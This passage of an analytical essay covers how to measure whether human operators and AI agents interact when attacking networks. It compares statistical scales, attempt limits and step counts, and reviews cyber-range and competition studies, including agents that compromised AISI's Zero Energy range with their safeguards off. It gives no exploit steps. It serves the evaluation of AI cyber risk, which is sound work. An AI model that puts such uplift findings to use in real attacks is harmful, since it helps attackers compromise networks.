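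Another objection is that a drug mixed with itself should show no interaction, and Roell and colleagues report that Bliss independence fails this test. In a simulated example from *Analysis of drug combinations*, two drugs have identical effects, and four units of either produce 25% of the maximum. For four units of each together, Bliss independence predicts 44% and addition predicts 50%, but eight units of one drug alone produce 91%. A mixture that reached 60% would therefore count as synergistic by both standards, even though its effect would be far smaller than that of eight units of either drug alone.

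The main rival benchmark, Loewe additivity, avoids this by comparing doses. The equivalent in a hacking trial would be to compare the team with two operators or two agents. A four-condition trial cannot make this comparison because it tests only one "dose" of each party. Drug trials have a similar problem, and *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* notes that their survival data are often insufficient to determine synergy.

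### Added ability

The operator and the agent may also work on the same problem together, so that each adds to the team's total ability. Psychologists have a standard way to model ability, item response theory, which they developed for educational tests. Each test taker has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the chance of a correct answer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

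On the logistic curve, the chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. In a hacking trial, attackers replace the test takers and targets replace the questions. Ability is latent, meaning that researchers infer it from the pattern of successes and failures.

Adding ability under this model is the same as multiplying odds. Suppose that all the targets in the main example are equally difficult. The scanner succeeds 5% of the time, so its ability is 2.94 units below the targets' difficulty. The operator adds 2.10 units and the agent adds 2.54. If these contributions add up, the team's ability is 1.69 units above the difficulty and its success rate is 84%, which is the odds benchmark. The actual rate of 75% corresponds to 1.10 units above the difficulty, about 0.6 units less than the sum.

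The figure of 84% depends on the logistic curve. Statisticians sometimes use the normal curve instead, which gives 81%, and there is no obvious reason why hacking should follow one or the other.

Item response theory can also describe successive stages. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) distinguishes compensatory models, which add skills together, from non-compensatory models, which give each skill its own chance of success and multiply the chances. For example, solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x requires skill with both fractions and equations, and being very good at fractions does not help someone who cannot handle equations.

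The table shows how much the expected team result depends on the structure of the attack when the scanner succeeds on 5% of targets and the operator and agent each succeed on 15%.

| How the attack works | Scale that shows no interaction | Expected team rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate routes, independent successes | Failure ratio | 24% |
| Separate routes, no shared successes beyond the scanner's | Difference | 25% |
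| Pooled ability, equally difficult targets | Odds ratio | 37% |
| Successive stages, one party improving each | Risk ratio | 45% |

### A separate ability for working with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, applied item response theory to 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without an AI model. Their method estimates separate abilities for working alone and working with AI, adjusting for the difficulty of each problem. The two abilities were distinct. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with AI, but not when working alone.

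GPT-4o, a model from 2024, raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they are measured against people working alone, so Vaccaro and colleagues would call them human augmentation. A blog post about the study, *Your smartest employees might be your worst AI collaborators* (2025), gives accuracies of 39% for Llama alone and 78% for people using it. Subtracting the 23-point gain puts people alone at about 55%. Under Bliss independence, the pair's expected accuracy would then be about 73%, and under simple addition it would be 94%. The observed 78% is above the Bliss figure and well below the additive one. This calculation is rough because it combines figures from two sources and doesn't correct for lucky guesses.

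The study estimates the ability to work with AI from the joint results, so it does not test the odds benchmark, which predicts those results from what the person and the AI can do separately. Psychologists have also modelled how two people's skills combine when they work together. *Psychometric Models of Small Group Collaborations* (Halpin and Bergner, 2018) proposed one such model and illustrated it with a school mathematics test.

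In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) reinterpret the 2025 results by defining synergy differently, as information about the outcome that is available only from the person and the AI jointly. They conclude that the study found synergy in this sense, but also describe the process that produced it as "additive at the latent level". The two statements are compatible because "additive" here means that a person's ability with AI and the difficulty of a problem have separate effects that add up. This additivity does not show that human ability and AI ability add up.

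People improved with AI even on problems that the AI could not solve alone, which helps to distinguish the models of joint work. If the person and the AI had worked separately and either's success had been enough, the AI would have added nothing on those problems, so that model cannot explain the improvement. One possible explanation that Riedl and Rosas discuss is that the AI drew out knowledge people already had.

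### Evidence that can tell the models apart

As with diseases, overall rates cannot identify the mechanism. Each model without interaction has three adjustable quantities (the scanner's rate, the operator's effect and the agent's effect). Matching the first three rates fixes all of them, so only the team's rate can test the model. If the prediction is wrong, either the parties influenced each other or the model was the wrong one. For instance, a team rate of 45% in the table above equals the no-interaction benchmark if the attack has successive stages, but is 21 points above the benchmark if it has independent routes.

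A test for interaction between causal pathways corresponds to a property of the underlying mechanism only under certain conditions. Plečko (2024) works out those conditions in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* and extends the method to the log-risk and log-odds scales.

Knowing which targets fell in which condition is more useful. If a target always gives the same result in the same condition, each model rules out a different pattern:

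- **Successive stages:** no target that withstands the scanner can fall both to the operator alone and to the agent alone. The operator's success would show that takeover needs no agent, and the agent's success would show that entry needs no operator, so the scanner would have succeeded too.
- **Alternative routes:** no target can fall to the team unless it also falls to the operator or the agent alone.
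- **Added ability on one scale:** the stronger attacker compromises every target that the weaker one does.

Chance blurs these patterns, which is another reason to attack each target several times in each condition.

It may be unrealistic to measure people and AI on a single scale of ability. In *Do great minds think alike?*, Gor, Daumé and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 quiz answers from 155 people and about 70 AI systems and found distinct patterns of skill.

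Results on individual problems can also show whether skills add or multiply. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested language models on 1,040 planning problems and compared several item response models. The model that multiplied two abilities, judging what an action would do immediately and judging which goals were reachable, predicted 86.1% of held-out results correctly. Models that added two abilities or used only one predicted 84.7%. The gap is small, but the multiplicative model also did better on measures of fit that penalise complexity. The study tested language models alone, so it does not show how a person's skills combine with an agent's.

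Tamano and colleagues review simulations in which additive and multiplicative models fitted the same data almost equally well, especially when people who were good at one skill tended to be good at the other. The models differ most for people who are strong in one skill and weak in another, and the additive model underestimates their stronger skill. A hacking trial that compares the models would therefore be more informative with operators whose skills are uneven than with all-rounders.

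Records of each stage are the most direct evidence. In the two-stage example, the team is expected to enter 60% of networks and complete the takeover in 75% of those. If it completed 90%, the operator would seem to have improved the agent's work at that stage. This comparison can mislead, because only attacks that get in reach the takeover stage. An operator who gets into better-defended networks may leave the agent with harder machines, which would lower the takeover rate even though the agent was as capable as before. Starting some runs inside the network would avoid this problem.

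Case-by-case records can also explain why a team falls short. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven medical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In a study of knee scans, the radiologists were right 76% of the time, a simulated AI 80% and the final decisions 77%. Bliss independence would predict 95%. At least one of the two was right in 95% of cases, so shared mistakes explain almost none of the shortfall. The radiologists usually rejected the AI's help, adopting its answer in 46 of the 284 cases where only the AI was right.

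In a study of bowel lesions, the benchmark was 94%, but only 80% of final decisions were right. At least one party was right in only 87% of cases, so shared mistakes account for about half of the shortfall. Choosing between two answers is probably less of a problem in hacking, because an attacker can often see whether an attempt has worked.

### Attacks that mix the models

Real attacks probably combine all three structures. An operator and an agent might separately look for a way in, pool their skill on a difficult step, and then depend on a later stage where only one of them can improve the result.

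Suppose that, in the two-stage example, the agent and the operator each raise entry from 20% to 60% and neither improves takeover, which stays at 25%. The separate success rates are still 5%, 15% and 15%. If the two look for a way in independently, the team enters 80% of networks and succeeds on 20% of targets. If they pool their ability at entry under the logistic model, the team enters 90% and succeeds on 22.5%. In the original version, where each improved a different stage, the team succeeded on 45%.

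The interaction contrast is −5 points for independent routes at entry and +20 points in the original version, although the operator and agent don't influence each other in either case. An evaluator who has tested operators and agents only separately could not use their overall success rates to predict which result to expect. Recording where their attacks fail would help, because if both usually get in but fail at takeover, pairing them will add little.

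## Why a yes-or-no outcome makes the choice of scale matter more

A success rate cannot go above 100%, so the better the operator and the agent do separately, the less room the team has to improve on them. The interaction contrast is highest when the team compromises every target, which gives it an upper limit:

highest possible contrast = 1 − p10 − p01 + p00

In the main example, the upper limit is 100 − 30 − 40 + 5 = 35 points. If the team does at least as well as its better member, the contrast also cannot fall below minus the smaller of the two separate effects. The smaller effect here is the operator's 25 points, so the lower limit is −25 points. The table shows both limits as the agent improves, with the scanner still at 5% and the operator at 30%.

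| Agent's success rate | Lowest contrast | Highest contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −25 points | +35 points |
| 60% | −25 points | +15 points |
| 75% | −25 points | 0 |
| 90% | −25 points | −15 points |
| 100% | −25 points | −25 points |

The distance between the two limits is the share of targets that the agent fails to compromise alone. Once the agent passes 75%, the contrast must be negative. A laboratory that repeats its trial with each new model could therefore see the interaction turn from positive to negative simply because agents are getting better on their own. The contrast would still be correct as a count of compromises, but it would not be evidence that people had become worse at directing agents.

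The odds ratio has no such limit, but near 0% and 100%, small changes in the success rate can change the odds by a large factor. Suppose the agent compromises 90 of 100 targets and the scanner and operator perform as before. With no interaction on the odds scale, the team would compromise 98.7% of targets.

| Team's successes out of 100 | Team's odds | Interaction contrast | Ratio of odds ratios |
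|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 49 | −17 points | 0.67 (negative) |
| 99 | 99 | −16 points | 1.35 (positive) |
| 100 | Undefined | −15 points | Undefined |

When successes are rare, one more compromised machine can double the odds of success and reverse the interaction. In 100 trials, going from one success to two roughly doubles both the odds and the success rate, so odds ratios and risk ratios are both unstable near zero. Going from 50 successes to 51 raises the odds by only 4%.

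Some statisticians argue that differences are less likely than odds ratios to stay constant across groups, because a group's starting rate limits how large a difference can be. *Rejoinder to discussions on "Instrumental variable estimation of the causal hazard ratio"* (2022) calls this a common confusion. The limits arise only if one describes each group by its starting rate. One could instead use the odds product, which is the odds without treatment multiplied by the odds with it and puts no limit on the difference. For example, an odds product of 1 fits a rise from 40% to 60% as well as one from 5% to 95%. Starting rates are easier to think about, but that is no reason to expect real effects to depend on them. The objection doesn't help an evaluator who has already measured three of the four rates, because the limits in the first table then follow from arithmetic.

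### A team trial on Zero Energy

Agents have already reached the last row of the first table on one demanding test, a cyber range called Zero Energy. The range is a simulated company network for practice attacks, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) designed without any deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that those two OpenAI models compromised the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The counts were 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models worked without human help and with their cyber safeguards off. AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

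The test therefore supplies the agent-only condition and none of the other three. Suppose AISI added them and the team, like the agent, always succeeded. The contrast would be

100 − p10 − 100 + p00 = −(p10 − p00)

This is the operator's effect without the agent, with the sign reversed. It would be −25 percentage points if operators succeeded 30% of the time and a scanner 5%, and zero if neither ever succeeded. Either way, it measures only how well people do without AI. The ratio of risk ratios would be p00/p10, or 0.17 with the same rates, which again depends only on the operator and the scanner. The ratio of odds ratios would be undefined, and so would the failure measure, because the predicted and actual failure rates would both be zero.

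Such a trial could still reveal harm. If operators interrupted an agent that succeeds every time alone, and the team succeeded in only 9 of 12 runs, the interaction would be negative on every scale on which it can be calculated. But the trial could not show that operators make the agent more successful. Zorz reports that AISI suggested a person steering the agent could improve the results. For the two Astra models, any improvement would have to appear in time or cost.

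GPT-5.6 Sol might be the more informative partner. If the model and the scanner each always fail alone, the contrast is p11 − p10, so any gain operators got from the model would be a positive interaction. This would be true under both the difference and failure-ratio benchmarks, because both would equal the operator's own rate.

A perfect score from 12 runs also leaves the agent's true success rate uncertain. A true rate of 78% would produce 12 successes in a row about 5% of the time, so a team could be up to about 20 points better than the agent without the trial detecting it. On the odds scale, the range from 78% to 100% runs from about 3.5 to infinity. All 12 runs attacked the same network, so they measure how reliably the agent compromises that network, not what share of networks it could compromise. Counting even one unfinished run of GPT-6 Astra as a failure would change its record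 to 11 out of 12 and its odds from infinite to 11.

A harder version of the range might bring the agents' rates down from 100%. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff responding to the attack, and a mistake in its router settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the right level of difficulty is hard to choose in advance. AISI spent five months building the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to hold for much longer.

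One test can also combine a task that is too easy with one that is too hard. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests of nine models by the consulting firm Booz Allen. All nine scored near the maximum at finding a flaw that the testers had planted and zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. Neither task could have shown as well as one of middling difficulty whether a person and a model interact on the additive scale.

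The two Astra models have the same success rate but different speeds. Constantin gives the median time to compromise the range as 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least half its runs, but GPT-6 Astra would have failed in more than half. The time or number of attempts a trial allows therefore partly determines its success rates, which in turn affect the interaction.

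### How the number of attempts can decide the sign

Suppose the attackers in the main example may try each target several times, and a target counts as compromised if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on getting more correct answers from language models for a given cost, uses the same formula for a single problem:

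success rate after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The next table applies it to the example's rates. For the failure measure in the last column, a value below 1 indicates a positive interaction.

| Attempts | Scanner | Operator | Agent | Team | Interaction contrast | Ratio of odds ratios | Failure measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 40% | 75% | +10 points | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 51% | 64% | 93.8% | −12 points | 0.88 | 0.32 |
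| 3 | 14.3% | 65.7% | 78.4% | 98.4% | −31 points | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 83.2% | 92.2% | 99.9% | −53 points | 5.1 | 0.06 |

The operator, the agent and the way they work together are the same in every row, but the sign of the interaction changes with the number of attempts. With one attempt, the interaction is positive on the difference scale and negative on the odds scale. With two, it is negative on both. With three or more, it is negative on the difference scale and positive on the odds scale.

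Extra attempts change the differences because they help most where there is still room to improve. Between one attempt and five, the operator gains 53 points and the agent 52, but the team can gain only 25. The contrast eventually returns towards zero, from −56 points with 10 attempts to −36 with 20, because with enough attempts even the scanner compromises everything.

Odds change in the opposite direction because they grow very quickly near 100%. After five attempts the team fails on one target in 1,024, so its odds of success are 1,023 to 1. The odds benchmark, calculated from the other three rates, is only about 200 to 1.

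The failure measure keeps its direction because repeating an attack multiplies failure rates. Five attempts raise each failure rate, and therefore the measure, to the fifth power. A value of 1 stays at 1, and a value below 1 moves further below it. If attempts were independent, an evaluator could convert a one-attempt measure into a five-attempt measure. This is a good reason to prefer the failure ratio for comparing trials with different attempt limits.

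The problem nearly disappears when success is rare. If all four rates were a hundredth as large (0.05%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 0.75%), five attempts would raise the contrast from 0.10 to 0.47 percentage points, and it would stay positive. When the chance of success is this small, making five attempts multiplies it by nearly five. Researchers studying a rare disease can therefore extend follow-up with much less risk that the contrast reverses merely because the probabilities of falling ill approach 100%.

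### When attempts are not independent

The calculation assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. In practice, a machine that resists one attack is more likely than average to resist another. Suppose one machine in ten is immune to every attacker and the rest are slightly easier to break into than before, so that the first-attempt success rates remain 5%, 30%, 40% and 75%.

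| Attempts and targets | Scanner | Operator | Agent | Team | Interaction contrast | Ratio of odds ratios | Failure measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, either kind of trial | 5% | 30% | 40% | 75% | +10 points | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 5, all targets alike | 22.6% | 83.2% | 92.2% | 99.9% | −53 points | 5.1 | 0.06 |
| 5, one target in ten immune | 22.4% | 78.1% | 85.2% | 90.0% | −51 points | 0.13 | 2.4 |

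The immune machines reverse the interaction on odds and on failures because they account for nearly all of the team's remaining failures, and cooperation cannot prevent these failures. On the other machines, the failure measure is still well below 1. The failure measure loses its main advantage over the other scales once some targets are much harder than others. If a target always gave the same result in the same condition, extra attempts would leave the contrast at +10 points.

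Tests of language models commonly mix problems of different difficulty. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines repeated attempts at the same problems. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by the same factor with each new attempt. Averaged over a whole test, success often improves much more slowly, following a power law. The paper proves that this pattern arises exactly when the test has a particular concentration of problems that the model almost never solves. An average success rate from one attempt therefore isn't enough to predict the rate after five.

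Attempts can also influence one another. An operator may learn from a failure and do better next time, or may set off an alarm that makes later attempts harder. An agent that starts afresh each time learns nothing from earlier attempts unless someone gives it a record of them. Extra attempts might therefore help operators and teams more than agents working alone, which would change the contrast by an amount that could not be predicted from first attempts alone.

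The scoring rule can change which of two models looks better. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 76% at least once but none all eight times, while an Opus model completed 68% at least once and 24% all eight times. *Bank-World* notes that its figures for repeated success predict fresh attempts only if attempts at the same task are independent and equally likely to succeed.

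Some hacking tests use the "at least once" rule, which resembles the situation of an attacker who needs to get in only once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. This figure means little without the number of attempts.

Medical researchers handle a similar problem by stating a time limit. *Joint associations of baseline heavy physical work and waist-to-height ratio*, a study of back disorders in 270,971 people, calculates its interaction contrast from five-year risks and does not extend it to ten years because the data did not cover that long. A hacking trial could likewise state its limit on attempts or hours and record the result of every attempt, so that readers could recalculate the interaction for a shorter limit. The choice between attempts and hours matters because an agent can probably make several attempts in the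 time a person needs for one.

### Counting steps instead of successes

Another remedy is to record how far each attack gets. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is attractive. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet.

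Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more completions in the AI group would have raised the ratio to 1.18, reversing the direction of the effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Completion rates were low even though participants could repeat each task as often as they liked, so allowing many attempts does not guarantee a high success rate.

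The low completion rates also made interaction hard to study. Too few people completed the later tasks, so Hong and colleagues used only the cell culture task, which more than half of each group completed, to check whether AI helped some participants more than others. They found no clear difference in AI's effect by earlier experience with biology or with AI.

They then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and compared how many people in each group completed each step. The AI group was ahead on 21 steps and behind on one, the completion of the molecular cloning task. In a statistical model of the furthest step each person reached, the probability that AI helped was 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The step data are much more informative than a comparison of 4 completions with 5, although they are evidence about progress rather than completion.

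The model still depends on a scale because it is a proportional-odds model, which assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past each step of a task by the same number. An evaluator who used it in a trial with all four conditions would normally obtain a ratio of odds ratios, based on the odds of reaching a further step instead of the odds of success. The steps would add information and reduce the problem of rates near zero, but the evaluator would still have chosen to measure the interaction using odds instead of differences.

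Counting steps is useful in hacking tests for the same reason. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. The best run completed 22 steps, so all seven models would have scored zero on a yes-or-no outcome. But with the same computing budget, the average number of steps rose from 1.7 for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for one from February 2026. Ten times as much computing improved results by up to 59%. Step counts soon became less useful on this range because, as AISI notes, a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps by April 2026.

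An average number of steps counts every step equally, but some of these steps would take a human expert much longer than others. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), which would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The last 10 steps would take the other 8 hours, or about 48 minutes each, compared with about 16 minutes for each earlier step. The next table gives invented results for the four conditions and assumes that the hours are spread evenly across the first 22 steps and evenly across the last 10.

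| Measure of progress | Scanner | Operator | Agent | Team | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed | 11 | 22 | 22 | 27 | −6 steps |
| Hours of expert work | 3 | 6 | 6 | 10 | +1 hour |

The interaction is negative in steps and positive in hours. No result is close to zero or to the maximum of 32 steps, so the difference in sign is not a ceiling effect. Splitting the later steps into smaller ones would change the interaction in steps, even though the attacks would be the same.

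Psychologists have discussed this problem for decades. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) considers an experiment in which people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition than in the other. The experiment measures the chance of a correct answer, so the larger drop does not by itself show that the quality of the information in memory declined faster. Loftus draws four curves that could connect the two. Two of them preserve the interaction, one removes it and one reverses it. If researchers know only that better information produces more correct answers, they can safely interpret a crossover interaction but not one that some change of scale would remove.

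The argument applies more to steps than to compromises. An evaluator who wants to know how many machines an attacker will compromise can use the difference in success rates directly. A step usually matters as a sign of something else, such as ability or the chance of finishing the attack. An evaluator who measures steps instead of successes therefore loses the main practical reason for using differences, which is that they count the events people care about.

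Knowing the general shape of the curve can be enough to determine the sign of an interaction. Loftus shows that if the success rate rises more and more slowly as the underlying quantity increases, a positive or zero contrast in success rates implies a positive interaction in that quantity. A negative contrast leaves the sign undetermined. Independent attempts at identical targets produce a curve of this shape. In the repeated-attempts example, the +10 points after one attempt therefore imply a positive interaction on the failure scale, but the −53 points after five attempts do not imply a negative one. The rule does not hold for S-shaped curves such as the logistic.

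The same problem arises with time, even though time has no upper limit. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) use a 100-kilometre drive as an example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. Going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but going from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so equal increases in speed have unequal effects on time. They regard floor and ceiling effects as one form of this wider problem.

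Suppose that in a hacking trial the scanner takes 40 hours to compromise a target, the operator and the agent each take 20 hours alone, and the two together take 10. The agent cuts 20 hours from the scanner's time but only 10 from the operator's, which is a negative interaction. Measured as compromises per 100 hours, the four rates are 2.5, 5, 5 and 10. The agent then adds 2.5 to the scanner's rate and 5 to the operator's, which is a positive interaction. On the multiplicative scale there is no interaction, because the agent halves the time in both cases.

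## What published hacking studies show on each scale

No published hacking study appears to have covered all four conditions with random assignment. Each study covers one or two, and none includes a "neither" condition, such as a scripted scanner. The studies still allow comparisons between pairs of conditions, and in at least one comparison the direction of the result depends on the scale.

Five studies come closest. Two are from RAND, the randomised trial by Aguirre and colleagues and the later retest with agents by Sperisen and colleagues. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran agents alongside human teams in a university hacking competition (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*). Hack The Box's company report *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* (March 2026) compares AI-assisted teams with human-only teams in NeuroGrid, an online competition. Lin, Jones and colleagues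 (2025) had professionals and agents search a live university network for weaknesses (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*).

| Study | Neither | Operator only | Agent only | Both | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes, with chatbots | Yes, of access to AI |
| Sperisen and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No |
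| Tang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hack The Box | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lin and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Novices and technical participants

The RAND trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of its 157 participants could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on challenges that included three complete attack chains. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. The estimates for completing a chain were generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so those chains provide little evidence about interaction on any scale.

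Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger uplift for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger performers. Whether AI helped novices more in relative terms depends on how many people in each group would have completed the chain without it. The next table uses invented rates whose differences match the trial's.

| Group | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio | Failure ratio |
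|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 28% | +18 points | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0.80 |
| Technical, if 40% succeed without AI | 40% | 45% | +5 points | 1.13 | 1.2 | 0.92 |
| Technical, if 80% succeed without AI | 80% | 85% | +5 points | 1.06 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| Technical, if 93% succeed without AI | 93% | 98% | +5 points | 1.05 | 3.7 | 0.29 |

If the technical group started at 40%, AI helped novices more on every scale. If it started at 80%, AI eliminated a quarter of the technical group's failures but a fifth of the novices', so AI helped the technical group more on the failure ratio. If it started at 93%, AI helped the technical group more on the odds ratio as well.

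A reversal on the odds scale would require an extreme starting rate in the technical group, whatever the novices' starting rate. The novices' 18-point rise multiplies their odds of success by at least 2.07, the value for a rise from 41% to 59%. The technical group's 5-point rise can exceed that only if it starts above about 90% or below about 5%. Neither seems likely for technical participants on the easiest chain, given that almost all of them failed the others. A reversal in the ratio of failure rates is easier to imagine. If 10% of novices succeeded without AI, it requires only that more than 75% of the technical group did.

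Chance is probably a bigger problem than the choice of scale. If the trial had four equal groups of about 39 people, and 80% of the technical group succeeded without AI, the 13-point gap between the two uplifts would have a standard error of about 12 points. Nobody randomised skill, so other differences between the two kinds of people could also explain the gap.

The trial found the largest uplift for novices on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people the basic skills or the motivation to continue. Risk ratios are the natural scale for testing this explanation. Suppose that AI raised the share of novices who got past the first questions from 40% to 60%, and that a quarter of those novices finished the chain with or without AI. Completion would rise from 10% to 15%. The risk ratio would be 1.5 at both points, while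 the difference would shrink from 20 percentage points to 5. Onboarding alone would therefore make the difference fall along the chain, but a rising risk ratio would suggest that AI also helped with later questions.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was significant. Both figures exclude participants who failed. If AI let some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, the figures understate how much time it saved the rest.

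### The same challenges with agents

Sperisen and colleagues gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to work around hung processes. This is close to an agent-only condition with a success rate of 100%.

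The interaction contrast is meaningful only if the same AI system is used with and without a person. Together, the two RAND studies cover three conditions on the same challenges, but the people had chatbots, while the agent that worked alone was a newer system. On the hardest challenges, people succeeded almost 0% of the time both with and without AI, and the agent succeeded every time. If a scanner would also have failed, the contrast is 0 − 0 − 100 + 0 = −100 points, which would mean that adding a person makes all of the agent's attacks fail. A person with Claude Code would presumably succeed too, which would make the contrast 100 − 0 − 100 + 0 = 0.

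In the retest, one AI model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. This can happen in any trial that attacks the same machine more than once. In a four-condition trial, an agent could use whatever the operator had left behind, and the laboratory would credit the agent with the operator's work. Restoring each machine between attempts prevents this.

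An operator can no longer raise the success rate on RAND's challenges. The same is true of Zero Energy, a range that two OpenAI models compromised without human help, according to Zorz. Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include active defenders, who can detect an attack and respond to it.

### Retrying an agent's failures

Tang and colleagues hosted a 24-hour competition on a university campus, with 17 challenges that nobody had seen before. Of the 95 participants, 41 joined the study and received an AI assistant. The researchers also tested four agents with three Claude models each, allowing up to three attempts per challenge. The best of these 12 combinations solved 12 of the 17 challenges (71%) and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams.

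The researchers then asked the agent's developers to retry the five challenges it had failed, with a person guiding it. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 points and put the agent in first place. In one of these, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display, which its test environment lacked. The person steered it away from that approach, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and prompted it to look at more of the code.

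At face value, human guidance raised the success rate from 12/17 to 14/17. That is a difference of 12 percentage points, a risk ratio of 1.17, an odds ratio of 1.9 and a failure ratio of 0.6. These figures don't measure interaction, and they are biased estimates of the effect of guidance.

The bias arises because the developers retried only the failures, so guidance could only raise the number solved. A person might have misdirected the agent on some of the 12 challenges it solved alone. If the results on the other five are held fixed, a team working on all 17 could have solved anywhere from 2 to 14.

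The agent also got an extra attempt at the five challenges it had failed, and it might have solved some of them without guidance. If another unguided attempt had a 20% chance of success on each, the agent would have solved two or more of the five about 26% of the time. To separate the effect of guidance from the effect of trying again, the researchers would have had to run guided and unguided attempts on all 17 challenges with the same budget.

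Even an unbiased estimate would not have been enough, because the study had no group without AI. The interaction contrast compares what a person adds to the agent with what the same person adds to a scanner:

contrast = (p11 − p01) − (p10 − p00)

The study's 12 points estimate only the first bracket. Suppose a scanner would have solved none of the challenges. If the developers could have solved one challenge without AI, the contrast would be 14 − 1 − 12 + 0 = +1 challenge, or about +6 points. If they could have solved four, the contrast would be −2 challenges, or about −12 points. Results from the competition's human teams cannot supply the missing rate, because the study's participants had the AI assistant.

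Most human teams scored below the best agent, even though participants could use the same Claude models. A team scoring below its better member would usually mean a negative interaction on every scale, but this result is harder to interpret because the teams and agents also used the models differently. Participants used a chat assistant and typically ran the suggested commands themselves, while the best agents could install tools and run commands directly. Tang and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to poor prompts and missing context.

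The choice of agent also matters. The 12 combinations of agent and model solved between 1 and 12 of the 17 challenges, and the best agent's score fell from 12 to 3 when it ran on the weakest model. Any interaction estimate would therefore apply only to the agent and model tested.

Outside hacking, *UpBench* (2025) uses a similar procedure to test AI agents on real jobs from the labour market. People give feedback on the jobs an agent fails, and the agent tries again. The "rescue rate", the share of failed jobs that then succeed, was 18% to 23% for the three agents tested. This rate is one minus the failure ratio, so it was 40% for the hacking agent. The three *UpBench* agents also had similar gains in success rate, of 11.5 to 14 percentage points. As a proportion of the first-attempt success rate, however, the gains ranged from 29% to 71%, because the same gain is proportionally larger for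 an agent that starts lower.

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) compares three approaches in another student competition, held in 2025: people using AI step by step, autonomous agents, and a mixture of the two. The autonomous and mixed entries completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing and tool use. All three approaches used AI, so this comparison also lacks an operator-only rate.

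### AI-assisted and human-only teams

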